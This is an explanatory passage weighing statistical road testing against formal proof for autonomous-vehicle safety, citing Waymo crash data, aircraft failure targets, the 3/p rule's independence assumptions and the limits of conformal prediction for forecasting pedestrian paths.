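The strongest argument for statistical evidence is that it comes from testing the real system. A road test includes the sensors, the software, the brakes and actual pedestrians, whereas a proof covers a mathematical model of some of these. Nobody has equations for how pedestrians behave, so any proof about them relies on assumptions that someone must check statistically anyway. Statistical methods also work with any network, so a manufacturer can use the most accurate predictor available instead of one small enough to verify.

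Large fleets can also collect a lot of data. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them employees of the robotaxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless travel with human driving and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Injuries are common enough to make this comparison informative, but deaths are much rarer, and 56.7 million miles is only about a fifth of the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated.

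The main problem with testing for rare disasters is that the evidence comes too late. A manufacturer can collect tens of millions of hours of driving only by putting many cars on the road, which exposes the public to the risk the test is meant to measure. Designers of large aircraft aim for an even stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours. Testing this directly would take about 3 billion hours, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

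The 3/p rule also assumes that the trials are independent and match the conditions of later use. A thousand hours on the same sunny street provide much less information than a thousand hours in varied traffic. A software update can introduce a new fault, so a manufacturer has to explain why hours driven with the old version still count. All the cars in a fleet may share a fault, so a single unusual situation, such as a new type of road sign, could cause many crashes on the same day.

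These objections are good reasons to require proof where a failure could kill someone and engineers can state the requirement precisely, as they can with the safe-distance rule for highways. No similar rule exists for where a pedestrian will walk. Conformal prediction can reliably estimate how often a forecast of the pedestrian's path is wrong, but an error rate of 5% or even 1% per run is far too high for it to be the only protection against a collision. At a 5% error rate per pedestrian, a car that passes 20 pedestrians a day will get an average of one forecast wrong each day.
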